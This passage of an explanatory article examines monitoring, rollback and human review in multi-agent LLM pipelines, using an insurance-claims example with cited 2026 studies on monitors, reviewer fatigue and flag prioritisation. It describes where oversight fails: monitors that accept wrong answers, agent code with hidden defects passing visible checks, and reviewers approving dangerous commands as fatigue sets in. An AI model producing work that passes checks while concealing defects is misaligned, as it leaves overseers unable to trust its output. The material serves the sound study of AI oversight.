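The arithmetic is right, but the individual figures behind the average range from 19% on CommonGen-Hard to 73% on GSM-Hard. On GSM-Hard, the pipeline without COCO did worse than Qwen3-8B alone, so about four of the six points COCO added only made up for that loss. The larger model was a reference outside the pipeline, and it might have scored higher with the same pipeline and monitor. The claim that COCO reaches 95.1% of the larger model's performance is also less impressive than it sounds, because the pipeline already reached 89.3% without COCO.

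When Qwen did the work, using a different model as the monitor made almost no difference, with means of 74.4 and 74.2. When Llama did the work, a Qwen monitor raised the mean from 58.1 to 63.6, while a Llama monitor raised it only to 58.5 and lowered the GSM-Hard score by 4.5 points. But Qwen is the stronger model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the Qwen monitor helped Llama more because it was more capable or because it was a different model.

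It is also unclear how much the record of the failed attempt helped. The average score on GSM-Hard and MBPP rose from 64.5 to 69.0 with monitoring and rollback alone. Letting the monitor reason step by step raised it to 71.5, and adding reflection raised it to 72.2. Reflection without that reasoning lowered the average to 68.3, which Liang and colleagues attribute to wrong text in the prompt confusing the model. They report no version that reran the stage without the failed output, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt itself.

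They also give a proof that the exchange between monitor and stage eventually ends. The proof assumes that every objection makes an acceptable answer more likely. "Acceptable" means that the monitor accepts the answer, so a monitor that missed the date error would accept the insurer's wrong letter at once.

The researchers chose by hand which stages to monitor. If the insurer monitored only stage 5, a rollback to that stage would still leave the wrong date in place. The pipeline keeps running during monitoring, so the payment agent must wait for the monitor's result.

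### What can't a rollback undo?

A rollback restores whatever the saved state contains, including any errors. In 56 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the saved state would have included a faulty plan, task description or stopping rule. Such a fault needs correcting before the agents start again.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) treats recovery as a decision about when to review a run, where to resume and what information to keep. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. The insurer would want to keep the note "3 July conflicts with the invoice" and discard the conclusion "policy in force".

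Restoring a saved state does not undo emails or payments. If the payment agent has already transferred €1,450 when the pipeline is restored to stage 2, the restored agent has no record of the transfer and may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a unique key, so that the bank ignores a repeat. But an agent rewrites its request after a restart, and a key based on the request's wording may no longer match. The insurer should base the key on the claim number instead, and keep its list of completed payments where a rollback can't erase it.

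Some systems prepare a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a purchase. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM runs these actions in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS has an undo agent that records what the other agents did. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before anyone approves an action, so a reviewer can see whether it can be undone. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that compensation depends on someone having prepared a suitable action, and that researchers have rarely measured how often recovery succeeds. The insurer can ask the customer to return the money or send her a corrected letter, but she may have spent the money and has already read the first letter. It is better to put actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and letters, last and hold them until every check has finished.

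### How much work do 1,350 flags make?

Asking a person to check every flagged output can quickly create a lot of work. The detector in the earlier example flagged 13.5 of every 100 outputs. If the insurer runs 1,000 claims through ten stages, a person would have to check 1,350 of the 10,000 outputs. About 950 of these flags would be false alarms. If flags at different stages are independent, about 77% of the claims would have at least one flag.

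*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long review takes. People working with a coding agent spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, 1,350 flags take 243 hours. If the 1,000 claims are a day's work and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours, the insurer needs about 40 reviewers, or about 22 at 5.8 minutes per flag. Comparing two dates is much quicker than checking a program, but even at two minutes per flag the insurer would need seven or eight reviewers.

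### How well do people review agents' work?

In the same study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Experience with Python helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

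If the insurer's reviewers did no better than the participants, they would correct only about 158 of the 400 real errors among the 1,350 flags. They would probably correct more, because the participants weren't warned about the hidden defects and readily noticed failures that came with an explanation. A flag should therefore give the reason, such as "accident date is after the repair", and show the two documents.

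Repetition makes reviewers less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and the article gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier. Still, a reviewer who handles hundreds of flags a day would face a similar problem.

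The kind of decision may matter too. Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed. This may be because plans need changing more often, or because people think harder about one substantial decision than about many small ones.

Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. The display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier part of the study, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The insurer's reviewer, like a judge model, should therefore see the invoice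 first.

Sending more cases to reviewers can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that if reviewers tire, safety is highest when they see only some of the actions. It also reports only moderate agreement between reviewers about which of 125 agent actions were risky (kappa 0.52). Most studies of human oversight use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so an insurer should test its own reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the queue and tracking how many the reviewers find.

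### Which flags should people see first?

With two reviewers working six hours each, the insurer can give 10.8 minutes to only 66 of its 1,350 flags, or about 5%. It should choose them by the loss that a review would prevent. If $p$ is the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the loss if it goes through and $t$ the review time, a simple ranking score is

$$\frac{pL}{t}.$$

The figures below are invented, and they assume that the reviewer always finds the error.

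| Flag | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Review time | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident date is after the repair | 60% | €1,450 | 5 minutes | €174 |
| Unusually large payment | 10% | €9,000 | 10 minutes | €90 |
| Repair estimate slightly high | 30% | €200 | 10 minutes | €6 |
| Customer's name misspelt in a letter | 90% | €5 | 1 minute | €4.50 |

Ranking by the chance of error alone would put the misspelt name first. The loss should include harm to the customer and be higher for actions the insurer can't reverse.

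There is some experimental support for considering consequences. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AECG*, had a system review the stored procedures that its agents reuse, after the researchers had deliberately corrupted some of them. It could review only a fixed number, and it ranked them by how much their reliability had fallen, how often agents used them, and how many later decisions they could affect. The last of these is

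$$\sum_v \gamma^{d(v)-1},$$

where the sum covers every later decision $v$, $d(v)$ is its distance in steps, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that gives distant decisions less weight. After the corruption, the agents' success rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than when the system ranked by reliability alone, and 8.4 points higher than with random reviews. The reviews were automatic, and the agents used GPT-4.1 mini.

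The insurer's score has to include the direct cost of an action as well as its effect on later stages. If it counted only later decisions, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ an output at stage 2 of a ten-stage chain would score 5.7 and one at stage 10 would score zero, even though stage 10 may be the one that pays out the money.

The insurer can also shorten the queue by grouping flags with the same cause. If the wrong date triggers alarms at stages 2, 3 and 5, the dependency record links all three to one entry, so a reviewer opens the invoice only once. The insurer also needs a default for flags that nobody has time to read. It could let a draft letter continue with a warning, but hold a payment until someone has looked at it. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the pipeline, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when reviewers can't keep up with the queue. They also recommend giving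 reviewers the authority to stop a workflow and reverse actions that the agents have prepared but not yet carried out.
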